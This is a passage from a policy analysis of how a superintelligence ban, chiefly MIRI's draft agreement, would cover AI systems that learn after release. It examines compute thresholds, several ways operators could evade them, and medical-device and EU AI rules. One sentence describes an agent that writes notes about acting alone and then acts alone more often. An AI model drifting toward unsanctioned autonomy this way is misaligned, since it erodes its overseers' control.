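The reach rule could still forbid systems that would do no harm. A hospital assistant that learns the routines of each ward might become superintelligent if an expert coached it for a year, but no hospital would want to do this. Governments allow people to study medicine even though they could learn to make poisons. The comparison isn't exact, since nobody can make ten thousand copies of a student overnight, but it shows that banning systems for what they can learn could mean losing many useful ones.

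Sutskever told Patel that he had come to see gradual deployment of AI as more important, because people find it hard to imagine powerful systems until they see them. A strict reach rule would prevent gradual deployment of the fastest learners. He also said it would help if the power of the most powerful superintelligence "was somehow capped", but he wasn't sure how to do that.

Broad bans are also harder to enforce. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes possible laws against systems capable of "unrestricted self-learning" as morally clear but difficult in practice, because prohibition may only drive a technology underground or offshore. Any ban has this problem to some extent, and it gets worse when the banned products are useful and have not hurt anyone.

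Developers could avoid much of the loss by limiting what a system can learn and remember. The hospital assistant might become lawful if it learned only from ward schedules and its memory had a fixed size. A ban could also include exemptions. MIRI's draft would let its technical body authorise activities it considers safe, including some medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even if they required training above the usual limits.

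The probability rule would allow more of these systems because it depends on how people are likely to use them. But an attacker can give a system unusual inputs, so a low probability under ordinary use is a good reason to allow the system only if its operator can keep those inputs out.

### Acting before the crossing

The present-capability rule has the opposite problem, because any capability test detects a superintelligence only once one exists. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a related objection to proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever leads to human extinction: if the law applies only after the outcome, nobody will be left to enforce it. MIRI's definition mostly avoids this objection because it depends on what a system could do, so an authority could act before the system did it. But the dangerous system would already exist.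 Scher and colleagues warn that governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive.

The lawyer's post recommends banning measurable precursors, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or acquire resources at scale. It also predicts that companies will go right up to any legal line, as multinationals do with tax. Its model is nuclear control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These thresholds limit the potential to make a bomb. Eight kilograms is roughly the amount of plutonium at which inspectors can't rule out that somebody could make one.

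A present-capability rule could have a similar effect if it tested systems against a threshold well below superintelligence. Some AI companies' safety policies already work roughly this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that refers to a "safety buffer" and accounts for capability improvements after the risk assessment. The review gave that policy only 25% for its treatment of later improvements, partly because the policy didn't explain how the company had ensured the buffer was wide enough.

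The size of an adequate buffer depends on how fast the system learns:

buffer ≥ learning rate × (time between tests + time needed to stop the system)

For the learner that gains a point a week, with tests every 13 weeks and four weeks to shut it down, the buffer must be at least 17 points, so the authority would have to set its working limit at 83 to keep the system from passing 100. A system that learned twice as fast would need a buffer of 34 points. The authority therefore has to estimate how far a system could learn, even under a rule that officially covers only present capability. Merging many instances could take a system past the whole buffer at once, which is a good reason to require a test before any merger takes effect.

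The most practical approach seems to be to test a system's present capability regularly and set a working limit far enough below the ban's threshold to allow for what the system could learn between tests. This wouldn't work for a learner as fast as the one Sutskever describes, because the margin needed might be larger than the whole gap between the system's capability at release and the threshold. The authority would have to refuse such a system at release.

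MIRI's draft agreement offers a way to cover a system that could learn to become superintelligent without measuring precisely how capable it could become. Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on the capability of the finished system, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training, and they don't know where the point of no return is. Their draft therefore forbids states to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward" superintelligence. They contrast this with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people and doesn't try to stop anyone from making one accidentally. A system that became superintelligent by learning after release would be a similar accident, because its developers need not have designed it to do so.

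Releasing Sutskever's learner would plausibly be a material advance from the first day, whatever it scored, because it would be released to learn every job, while putting a slow learner on a furniture shop's help desk probably would not be. Many cases will fall in between, and the word "materially" gives little guidance on them. Later articles of the draft narrow the phrase by listing dangerous activities, but these mostly concern large training runs, chips and research. A deployed system that kept improving through its work could fall outside them unless the law counted its learning as training.

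## When learning in use counts as training

MIRI's draft agreement is the most detailed text for a superintelligence ban. It would restrict training based on the FLOP used, so its effect on a system that learns after release depends on whether that learning counts toward the total and how the authority calculates that total.

### The three limits in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", mostly its weights. They give pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. They define post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, as well as all further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect.

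| Size of the run | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report it in advance and wait for approval | Hobbyists won't reach this level by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if it is post-training | Forbidden | This prevents large changes to powerful models that already exist |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | This keeps new models below the level at which the drafters expect danger |

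The highest limit is slightly below what developers were already using in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms. They included the post-training limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had put the weights of many online, so governments could no longer stop people from running these models, but they could still stop anyone from retraining them on a large scale.

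The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s would reach the lowest limit in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they are the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility under the draft.

Learning that changes a model's weights clearly meets the definition of a training run, which makes no exception for systems in public use. Cursor's five-hour cycle would count, and so would adjusting a model's weights after every message. This learning comes after pre-training, so it is post-training and the 10^23 limit applies. However, according to the drafters' notes, the lower limit is meant for models that predate the agreement, so a court that followed the notes might hold a newer model only to 10^24.

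### Why notes and skills use up none of the allowance

The draft treats memory files and skills differently. Its separate definition of "methods used to create frontier models" leaves out anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. Saved notes and skills reach the model as part of its prompt, so an agent could build up a large library of them without using any of its training allowance. Only the general ban on superintelligence and on material advances towards it would apply.

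Scher and colleagues recognise that a model can improve this way. In their notes on testing, they imagine someone discovering a prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. The agreement's technical body would look out for such discoveries and could respond by lowering the FLOP limits. Its director could do this alone for an initial 30 days. But a lower limit on training would not affect the notes that agents had already written.

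The notes on research are stricter and would restrict work on better algorithms for inference as well as training. A company might therefore not be allowed to research a better memory system, even though its customers' agents could still add to the existing one.

Writing notes, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's dreaming, also takes computation, but this is inference, which the draft's training limits do not count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that inference can partly replace training. By their estimate, a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request can match a model that had about 100 times more training. They recommend that regulators convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. But their rule is based on the computation used for each request.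 A note can take a great deal of inference to write and then improve thousands of later answers with little added computation, so the rule would also have to count the inference used to write the note.

### One long run or many short ones

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to process the text (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

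Suppose a model with 10^11 active parameters learns from 10^10 tokens of its users' conversations each day:

6 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^21 FLOP a day

If each day counts as a separate run, the model stays at 60% of the monitoring limit, so its operator never has to report anything. If all the learning counts as one run, it passes 10^22 FLOP after about 2 days, 10^23 after 17 days and 10^24 after 167 days. By the end of a year it has used 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what the agreement would allow for training a model from scratch.

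The draft's wording supports both readings. A "process" can go on for a long time, and one of the listed examples, iterative self-play, consists of many repeated rounds, which favours treating continued learning as a single run. But under the article on training, the developer must report a run before it starts, estimate its total FLOP and, if asked, hand over the final model. This only works if a run has a beginning and an end, and a system that learns indefinitely has no total and no final model. The draft also has no rule for how long a pause must last before the next update belongs to a new run, so an operator could stop the process every night and claim a new allowance.

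The single-run reading would close that gap, but hardly any operator could comply with it. Above the monitoring limit, the developer must submit all the training data in advance, but users haven't yet written the data this system would learn from. The technical body's staff would get supervised access to that data, which would consist of people's private conversations. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing before it began. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, was more lenient, because a developer could treat 30 days without a reply as approval.

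If an operator let the system keep learning past day 17, MIRI's draft would also require the authorities to assume that this unauthorised development beyond the limits was aimed at superintelligence, even if the operator only wanted to improve a shopping assistant.

### A million small learners

Suppose that every user has a separate copy of the model, and each copy learns only from its own user. A million copies each use 2 × 10^17 FLOP for learning. With 10^11 active parameters, each copy can learn from about 330,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels. Together the copies use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the post-training limit. But each copy uses only 1/50,000 of the monitoring limit, and at the speed the drafters assume, a single H100 could do its learning in less than four minutes.

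No article of the draft adds up separate training runs. The closest provision bars people from networking small groups of unmonitored chips into large ones, or moving them between sites to avoid monitoring, but it counts chips rather than training. Another article restricts research into decentralised training methods that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities or are designed to evade the limits. That might stop someone from inventing such a method, but it doesn't limit the total training done by people who use one.

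The definition of a chip cluster may help more, because it includes chips that are "networked to perform workloads together", even if they are far apart. If a million home computers regularly exchanged what they had learned, an authority could argue that they formed a single cluster outside the permitted facilities. Computers that learned separately would not count as a cluster.

This distinction seems right. If the copies never share what they learn, no single system has learned from more than a few novels' worth of text, and the total of 2 × 10^23 FLOP does not measure any one system's training. A model that combined all their updates would have learned from millions of novels' worth.

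Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggest a way of counting that would give this result. They recommend including all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, unless a specific exclusion applies. They had the EU's threshold for general-purpose models in mind, but the same idea works for post-training under a ban:

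P = the FLOP of every update since pre-training that helped to produce the current weights

P is 2 × 10^17 for a copy that has learned alone and 2 × 10^23 for a model that merges a million copies. For the model that learns from everyone's conversations, P passes 10^23 on day 17, no matter how many times the operator restarts the process. The operator would have to record each copy's ancestry. A company could do this on its own servers, but nobody could rely on such records for models that people had downloaded.

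A company might still reset the count through distillation, training a new model on an older model's outputs. On day 16 it could distill the model that had been learning into a new one, retire the old one and start again with P at zero. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can match the older model's ability with as little as a tenth of the computation. They suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for the new model, or regulating the new model whenever the older one was over the threshold. For a ban on large amounts of learning in use, it would be simpler to start the new model's P at the old model's value.

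### Laws and proposals that add up later training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies afterwards. A developer couldn't lower this total by splitting the learning into daily updates. But SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and its threshold is 100 times MIRI's highest limit.

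The EU's AI Act also uses a cumulative total, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning probably counts towards it. But the recital they rely on refers to work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a developer could argue that learning after release doesn't count. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26.

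Pistillo and Villalobos wrote mainly about an American executive order, since revoked, that didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. They didn't want regulators to track all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Including the aggregate would prevent an operator from avoiding the rule by keeping each day's learning below 15%.

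The 15% comes from research on how a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls as training grows. In the data they use, loss is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, and it varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to training. A fall of 2% is therefore large enough to be confident that the model has really improved. The computation needed for that is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

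or 14.4% more than the original amount, which they round up to 15%.

The choice of counting rule makes a large difference. For example, a model might have used 10^25 FLOP in its original training and now be learning at 6 × 10^21 FLOP a day.

| Rule | What it counts | When it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, with each day as a run | One day's updates | Never |
| MIRI's draft, with all learning as one run | All updates since the learning began | After 2 days for monitoring and 17 for the ban |
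| Pistillo and Villalobos | All updates, once they exceed 15% of the original training | After 250 days, when the updates start to count |
| SB 53 | The original training and the developer's later modifications | After 41 years |

A percentage limit is awkward for a ban because it gives the largest allowance to the models that took the most training. If the original training had used 10^26 FLOP, the 15% rule would exempt nearly seven years of learning at this pace. A percentage may reflect the likely improvement more accurately, since a large model needs more additional training to improve by the same proportion. But large models are also likely to be closest to the forbidden level, where even a small improvement matters, so MIRI's fixed limit is more cautious.

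Small amounts of training can also improve a model more than the 15% rule implies. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge this in a footnote, citing a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training computation.

### Telling inference from training

These counts are useful only if inspectors can find out what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft would let companies keep running existing services such as ChatGPT, so it has to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. It would require all large groups of chips to be in declared facilities. The model that learns from 10^10 tokens a day would need about 70 H100s running constantly for its training alone, so it would have to be in one of these facilities. A single user's copy would not have to be, because it needs only one chip for a few minutes.

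Inspectors at the facilities could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a facility with slow connections could answer users' questions but couldn't carry out a large training run.

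Learning in use blurs this difference. A system that learns from every conversation answers a user and then adjusts its weights, perhaps on the same chips and within the same second. Its operator could truthfully declare it as a chat service. The extra traffic between chips would depend on how often the weights changed and how many changed at once. If the system trained only a small added part of the network, there might be too little traffic for inspectors to notice or for slow cables to block.

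Rerunning the work would also become harder. An inspector can check a frozen model by choosing any question from the log, loading the approved weights and seeing whether they produce the recorded answer. If the model keeps learning, the inspector needs the weights it had when it gave that answer, either from a snapshot or by replaying every update since the last snapshot. At one byte per parameter, a snapshot of a model with 10^11 parameters takes up 100 gigabytes. One snapshot of each of a million copies would take up 100,000 terabytes, although an operator could save space by storing only the differences between them.

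If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This would shut down the lawful part of the service along with the suspect part, so millions of people could lose a chatbot because nobody could establish how much it was learning from them.

Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Their draft relies on this difference. Continual learning removes part of this advantage because using the system also changes it.

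Operators could restore much of the distinction between training and use by running them on different chips. One group of chips would sit behind slow cables and answer users, while another trained a copy of the model on the day's conversations. Inspectors could then measure the second group's computation directly and add it to P. Cursor already trains a separate copy before replacing the one in use, so a service like Cursor's could probably adapt, though it would learn a few hours late. A company that didn't want to wait could move its system's learning into notes and skills, which the FLOP limits don't cover. The draft might therefore change where systems store what they learn more than how much they learn.

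### How well computation tracks capability

Even a perfect count of FLOP would measure only how much arithmetic went into a system, but it would rise with every update to the weights. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that figure would stay the same even if the system then learned from its users for ten years.

Learning after pretraining can affect a model's capability a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

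But the link between computation and capability has weakened. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still regards computation as a crucial resource for research. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. Measured by computation alone, models below 10^26 FLOP fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

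The pseudonymous author backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes post-training, and worries that amounts of computing power too small to monitor could soon be dangerous. Another forum user replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. This is less of a problem for MIRI's limits because they are much lower. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, two years from now 10^23 FLOP of learning would achieve what takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP today.

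This is why their draft also restricts research. They particularly fear a breakthrough that makes much better use of fine-tuning or inference, since it could arrive with little warning. A highly efficient method of continual learning would be such a breakthrough. A system would learn more from each conversation, so its capability could rise quickly while its FLOP count barely increased.

Erben and colleagues still consider training computation the best measure available before deployment. They recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, but advise against using it to track a specific level of capability over time. A ban on superintelligence needs such a level. Passing 10^23 FLOP would be a good reason to test a learning system again, but an authority couldn't treat a lower total as proof that the system was still permitted.

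Low limits on training compute may hold up better than the overall trend suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers limited to runs below 10^24 FLOP would miss some of the benefit. This is less reassuring for a system that learns in use, because it may start from weights a developer produced in a very large run before the agreement took effect.

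## How existing rules treat products that keep changing

Regulators of medical devices, machines and aircraft have had to decide for decades when a changed product needs new approval. Their rules usually depend on whether the manufacturer planned the change and whether the product is still safe for its original purpose, and rarely on how much computation was used. A superintelligence ban could borrow parts of these rules, but it would have to set a maximum level of performance, while most of them set a minimum.

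### Change plans for medical devices

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished "locked" algorithms from adaptive ones, which learn in use and may later give a different output for the same input. The FDA acknowledged that traditional device regulation was not designed for adaptive algorithms. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. After a significant change, the manufacturer generally has to apply again, so a device that changed significantly every week could need a new application every week.

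The FDA's solution was the predetermined change plan, a description, approved in advance, of the changes a product may undergo without fresh approval. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The agency's current advice, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It is not binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan at all. A manufacturer that wants one should provide:

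- a description of the modifications, including whether software or people will carry them out, and whether all copies of the device will change in the same way
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

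FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The manufacturer's plan allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, finds that it processes images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, and releases it without applying again. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new application, because the plan doesn't mention doses.

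That device is hypothetical, but Fibresolve is a real one that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the FDA authorised Fibresolve's change plan along with the original device. The updated model had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears). The manufacturer also had to keep test patients out of the training data and check that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve is a locked device, so its plan covers replacing one fixed model with another, much like Cursor's cycle but slower.

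A plan can also cover a device that updates itself. The FDA includes "continuous learning" in its guidance, and in the webinar its officials suggested that manufacturers limit the range of automatic updates. They also recommended listing only a few specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

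Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Nobody appears to publish a count of authorised devices that learn continuously in use, but the share would be only 5.4% even if all 43 plans allowed it, which is very unlikely. Marketed devices are "generally locked", according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, so the best-known legal route for products that keep learning has mostly been used for locked ones.

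### Planned changes, and changes nobody can list

A change plan works when the manufacturer can predict what the product will learn. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) includes compatibility with new equipment, a retrained model and slight adaptations of the intended use among acceptable changes. The developer of CodeBot, Barez's imaginary coding assistant, could plan for it to learn each customer's house style and could test for that. But the developer couldn't list everything that thousands of security researchers might teach CodeBot over six months.

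*Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds no explicit provision in EU device law for approving algorithms that keep learning after release. A proposed reform would introduce change plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these would cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes.

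The American system compares devices with their original versions, an approach that would suit a ban well. A manufacturer can get a new device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version that the FDA originally reviewed. The impact assessment also uses the unmodified device as its baseline. This stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. If a ban let each update score up to one point higher than the previous version on some scale of capability, 50 updates could add 50 points without breaking the rule. Requiring every version to score within one point of the original would limit the total gain to one point.

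But the tests in a device plan are designed to catch updates that make a product worse. Fibresolve's manufacturer had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one, so a version ten times better would have passed. A ban would need the same comparison with the original, but it would have to stop any update that brought an unexpectedly large improvement.

According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's medical device regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use. A manufacturer may retrain a device on new data, but must submit it for review if its performance then differs by a statistically significant amount from that of the last registered version. Read literally, this rule covers improvements as well as declines.

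Statistical significance is a poor trigger for review on its own, because it depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the change. If a system's score rises from 80% to 85%, the difference is not significant when each version takes a separate test of 100 cases, but it is with 1,000 cases each. A company that wanted to avoid review could run a small test, so an authority would have to set both the size of the test and the amount of improvement that triggers review.

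### "Substantial modification" in the EU's AI Act

Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider (the company that puts it on the market) must assess whether it meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. When a system keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documents.

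Lawyers and researchers differ on how much the Act's exemption for planned changes achieves. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* treats change plans as something the Act already allows, while Afdideh and colleagues write that no EU instrument yet establishes an equivalent of the FDA's pathway. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the Act exempts planned changes but has no separate procedure in which a regulator examines and authorises a plan. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, providers also carry out the assessment themselves.

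The Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe the planned changes, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes. A provider might write only that its assistant will get better at its job with experience. If drafters copied this provision into a ban, a developer could argue that a system's growth into superintelligence was not a substantial modification because the developer had predicted it. A ban would therefore need an authority to approve the plan and a rule that no plan can permit a system to become superintelligent.

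Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. Providers must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. For example, if a recruitment tool wrongly rejected applicants from one college, the employer would hire nobody from there, and the tool would never receive the evidence that could correct it.

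An agent that writes notes about acting alone, and then acts alone more often because of those notes, is in a similar loop. The duty could help a ban's drafters address this kind of drift in how a system tends to behave, since it applies to the design of the learning process as well as its results. It would do little about growth in capability, because a system can become steadily more able without producing biased outputs.

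Providers have had little time to learn how these duties work in practice. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A different part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and there the main question about a change is who is responsible for it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, including further training after release, as part of the same model's life. If OpenAI let a model learn from its users for three years, it would still count as the same model, with OpenAI as its provider.

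Another company that modifies the model can become a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models). The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A customer whose copy learned at 6 × 10^21 FLOP a day, the rate in the earlier example, would reach it after 556 days. A user whose personal copy used 2 × 10^17 FLOP would be far below it.

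This division of responsibility makes sense for ordinary regulation because it spares thousands of small firms from duties they couldn't carry out, but it would work badly as a trigger in a ban. The customer in the example would already have used about 33 times as much computation as MIRI's draft allows for post-training. The developer's own updates never create a new model, so they would never trigger a test on that ground, however much the model learned.

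### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers some learning systems more directly. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a camera system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near.

The Regulation doesn't define the phrase, and lawyers and engineers disagree about what it means. On a narrow reading, it means a component that keeps learning after installation. In *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), the testing company Intertek favours a broad reading, under which a neural network frozen after training also counts. It argues that the risk comes from learned behaviour being hard to predict, whenever the learning took place. Intertek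 sells assessments of this kind, so it would gain from the broad reading, but its argument is fair, because a frozen network can still surprise its makers.

The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, since a frozen component has stopped evolving. It also fits the Regulation's detailed safety requirements, which refer to rules that a machine generates itself and to its "learning phase". But if the drafters had wanted to cover only learning after installation, they could easily have said so.

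The dispute matters because a carelessly worded ban on "self-evolving" AI might cover every neural network ever trained, or only the few that update their weights in use. A definition based on changes to the system's whole state would avoid this problem.

The safety requirements are more useful than the disputed phrase. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, in ways that could create a hazard. The machine may therefore learn to stack boxes faster, but not to ignore a person standing nearby. A ban could similarly protect a system's limits from its own learning. This is harder for a language model, whose refusals and skills share the same weights, than for a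 robot arm, where engineers can keep the safety function in a separate component and fence off the space around the arm.

### What triggers a new report on a frontier model

Rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) cannot rely on an intended use, so they use a mix of version changes, elapsed time and the developer's own judgement.

| Rule | What triggers a new report or assessment | Who decides whether it has happened |
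|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier case for accepting the risk no longer holds, and usually every six months for a developer's most capable models | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can question it |
| Anthropic's safety policy, 2024 version | A fourfold increase in effective computation, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements | The developer |
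| OpenAI's safety policy, 2025 version | A change in deployment that makes the old report inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | The developer |

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a new report. A company could choose a strict or lenient test, but the public could at least see which. Computation used in later training counts toward whether a model qualifies as a frontier model under the law, but it doesn't determine when a new report is due.

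The bigger difficulty is that the duty to report arises when a developer deploys a version. A model that learns every day is already deployed, and its developer may never deploy it again. The developer could reasonably argue that it released one model in January and has been running it ever since. Saved notes and skills are even less likely to count as a modified version, because they don't change the model itself.

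The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, handles this better. It calls for a new risk assessment when the risk changes, whatever the cause, and its examples of causes include further training, new tools and greater use of computation at inference. If a developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the assessment before putting the change on the market. Learning from users is a less clear case, because the developer deliberately chooses the update rule but doesn't choose what the model learns. For a ban, it would be safer to treat the choice of update rule as the deliberate change, so that the developer would have to assess what the rule could teach the model before switching it on.

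OpenAI's trigger, an unexpectedly large gain, is somewhat circular because someone has to test the system to discover the gain. A trigger based on computation is not much better. Measured in raw FLOP alone, the model in the earlier example would take nearly 14 years to reach four times its original training compute, so the six-month trigger in Anthropic's 2024 policy would matter far more. Anthropic has since switched to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

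A fixed interval is the simplest of these triggers to apply to continual learning, because nobody has to notice a change first. But six months is a long time for a system that learns quickly, so a ban would need shorter intervals for such systems. It also couldn't let companies decide, as they do now, whether their own products have changed substantially, because a company that expects a new test to end sales has a strong reason to decide that nothing substantial has changed.

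### Who is responsible for what a system learns

The companies that know most about AI models now also control what those models can do. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning could separate knowledge from control, because users would make lasting changes to their own copies and almost none of them could test the results.

He gives the example of a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who uses it for months unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. It isn't obvious which of them should pay, because the agent caused the change, but the developer understands the technology best, and the software company brought the model into an industry with known risks.

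Wilf-Townsend thinks learning after release weakens two common approaches to regulation. Rules about models identify the dangerous ones by their training computation or by tests at release, so they miss abilities that a copy gains later. Some scholars prefer rules about companies because they cover a developer's general conduct, but these also become less effective, since the important changes may happen after the developer has finished its work. He expects pressure to monitor individual copies, which could invade users' privacy, or to regulate how developers let their models change.

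His argument is strongest for models that learn on users' own computers. When a company hosts the system, users provide what it learns from, but the company still writes the update rule, stores the results and can switch the learning off. Cursor's staff, for example, could still correct Composer even though users influenced what it learned. A ban could therefore hold the host responsible even if the system learned only from its users. For downloaded models, only the rules on release can affect what happens afterwards.

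The EU's new Product Liability Directive supports the same division. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a defect came from software still under the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

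According to the preamble, continuous learning could count as a substantial modification. The law would then treat the changed product as newly on the market from the time of the change. The ten-year limit on liability would restart for most claims, so the maker of a system that kept learning could remain liable for much longer than the maker of a fixed one.

FDA approval protects some American medical device makers from certain lawsuits, but a device that has changed significantly by learning may no longer count as the one the agency approved. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that manufacturers could then lose their immunity. That risk gives companies a financial reason to keep their products close to the approved version, which the drafters of a superintelligence ban would welcome.

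These liability rules help answer a question the American bill leaves open: whether a customer "develops" superintelligence by giving a learning system more work. By the Directive's reasoning, the developer would be responsible, because it designed the system to change in ways it couldn't foresee. A ban could state this explicitly, with an exception for cases where a customer deliberately pushes a system towards superintelligence.

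Liability is much less useful for preventing a system from crossing the ban's threshold. The Directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so nobody could claim compensation merely because a system had become too capable. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption would cover some of the tools that let agents build their own skills. The threat of damages also deters a company only if somebody can collect them afterwards.

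### Known uses and tolerable errors

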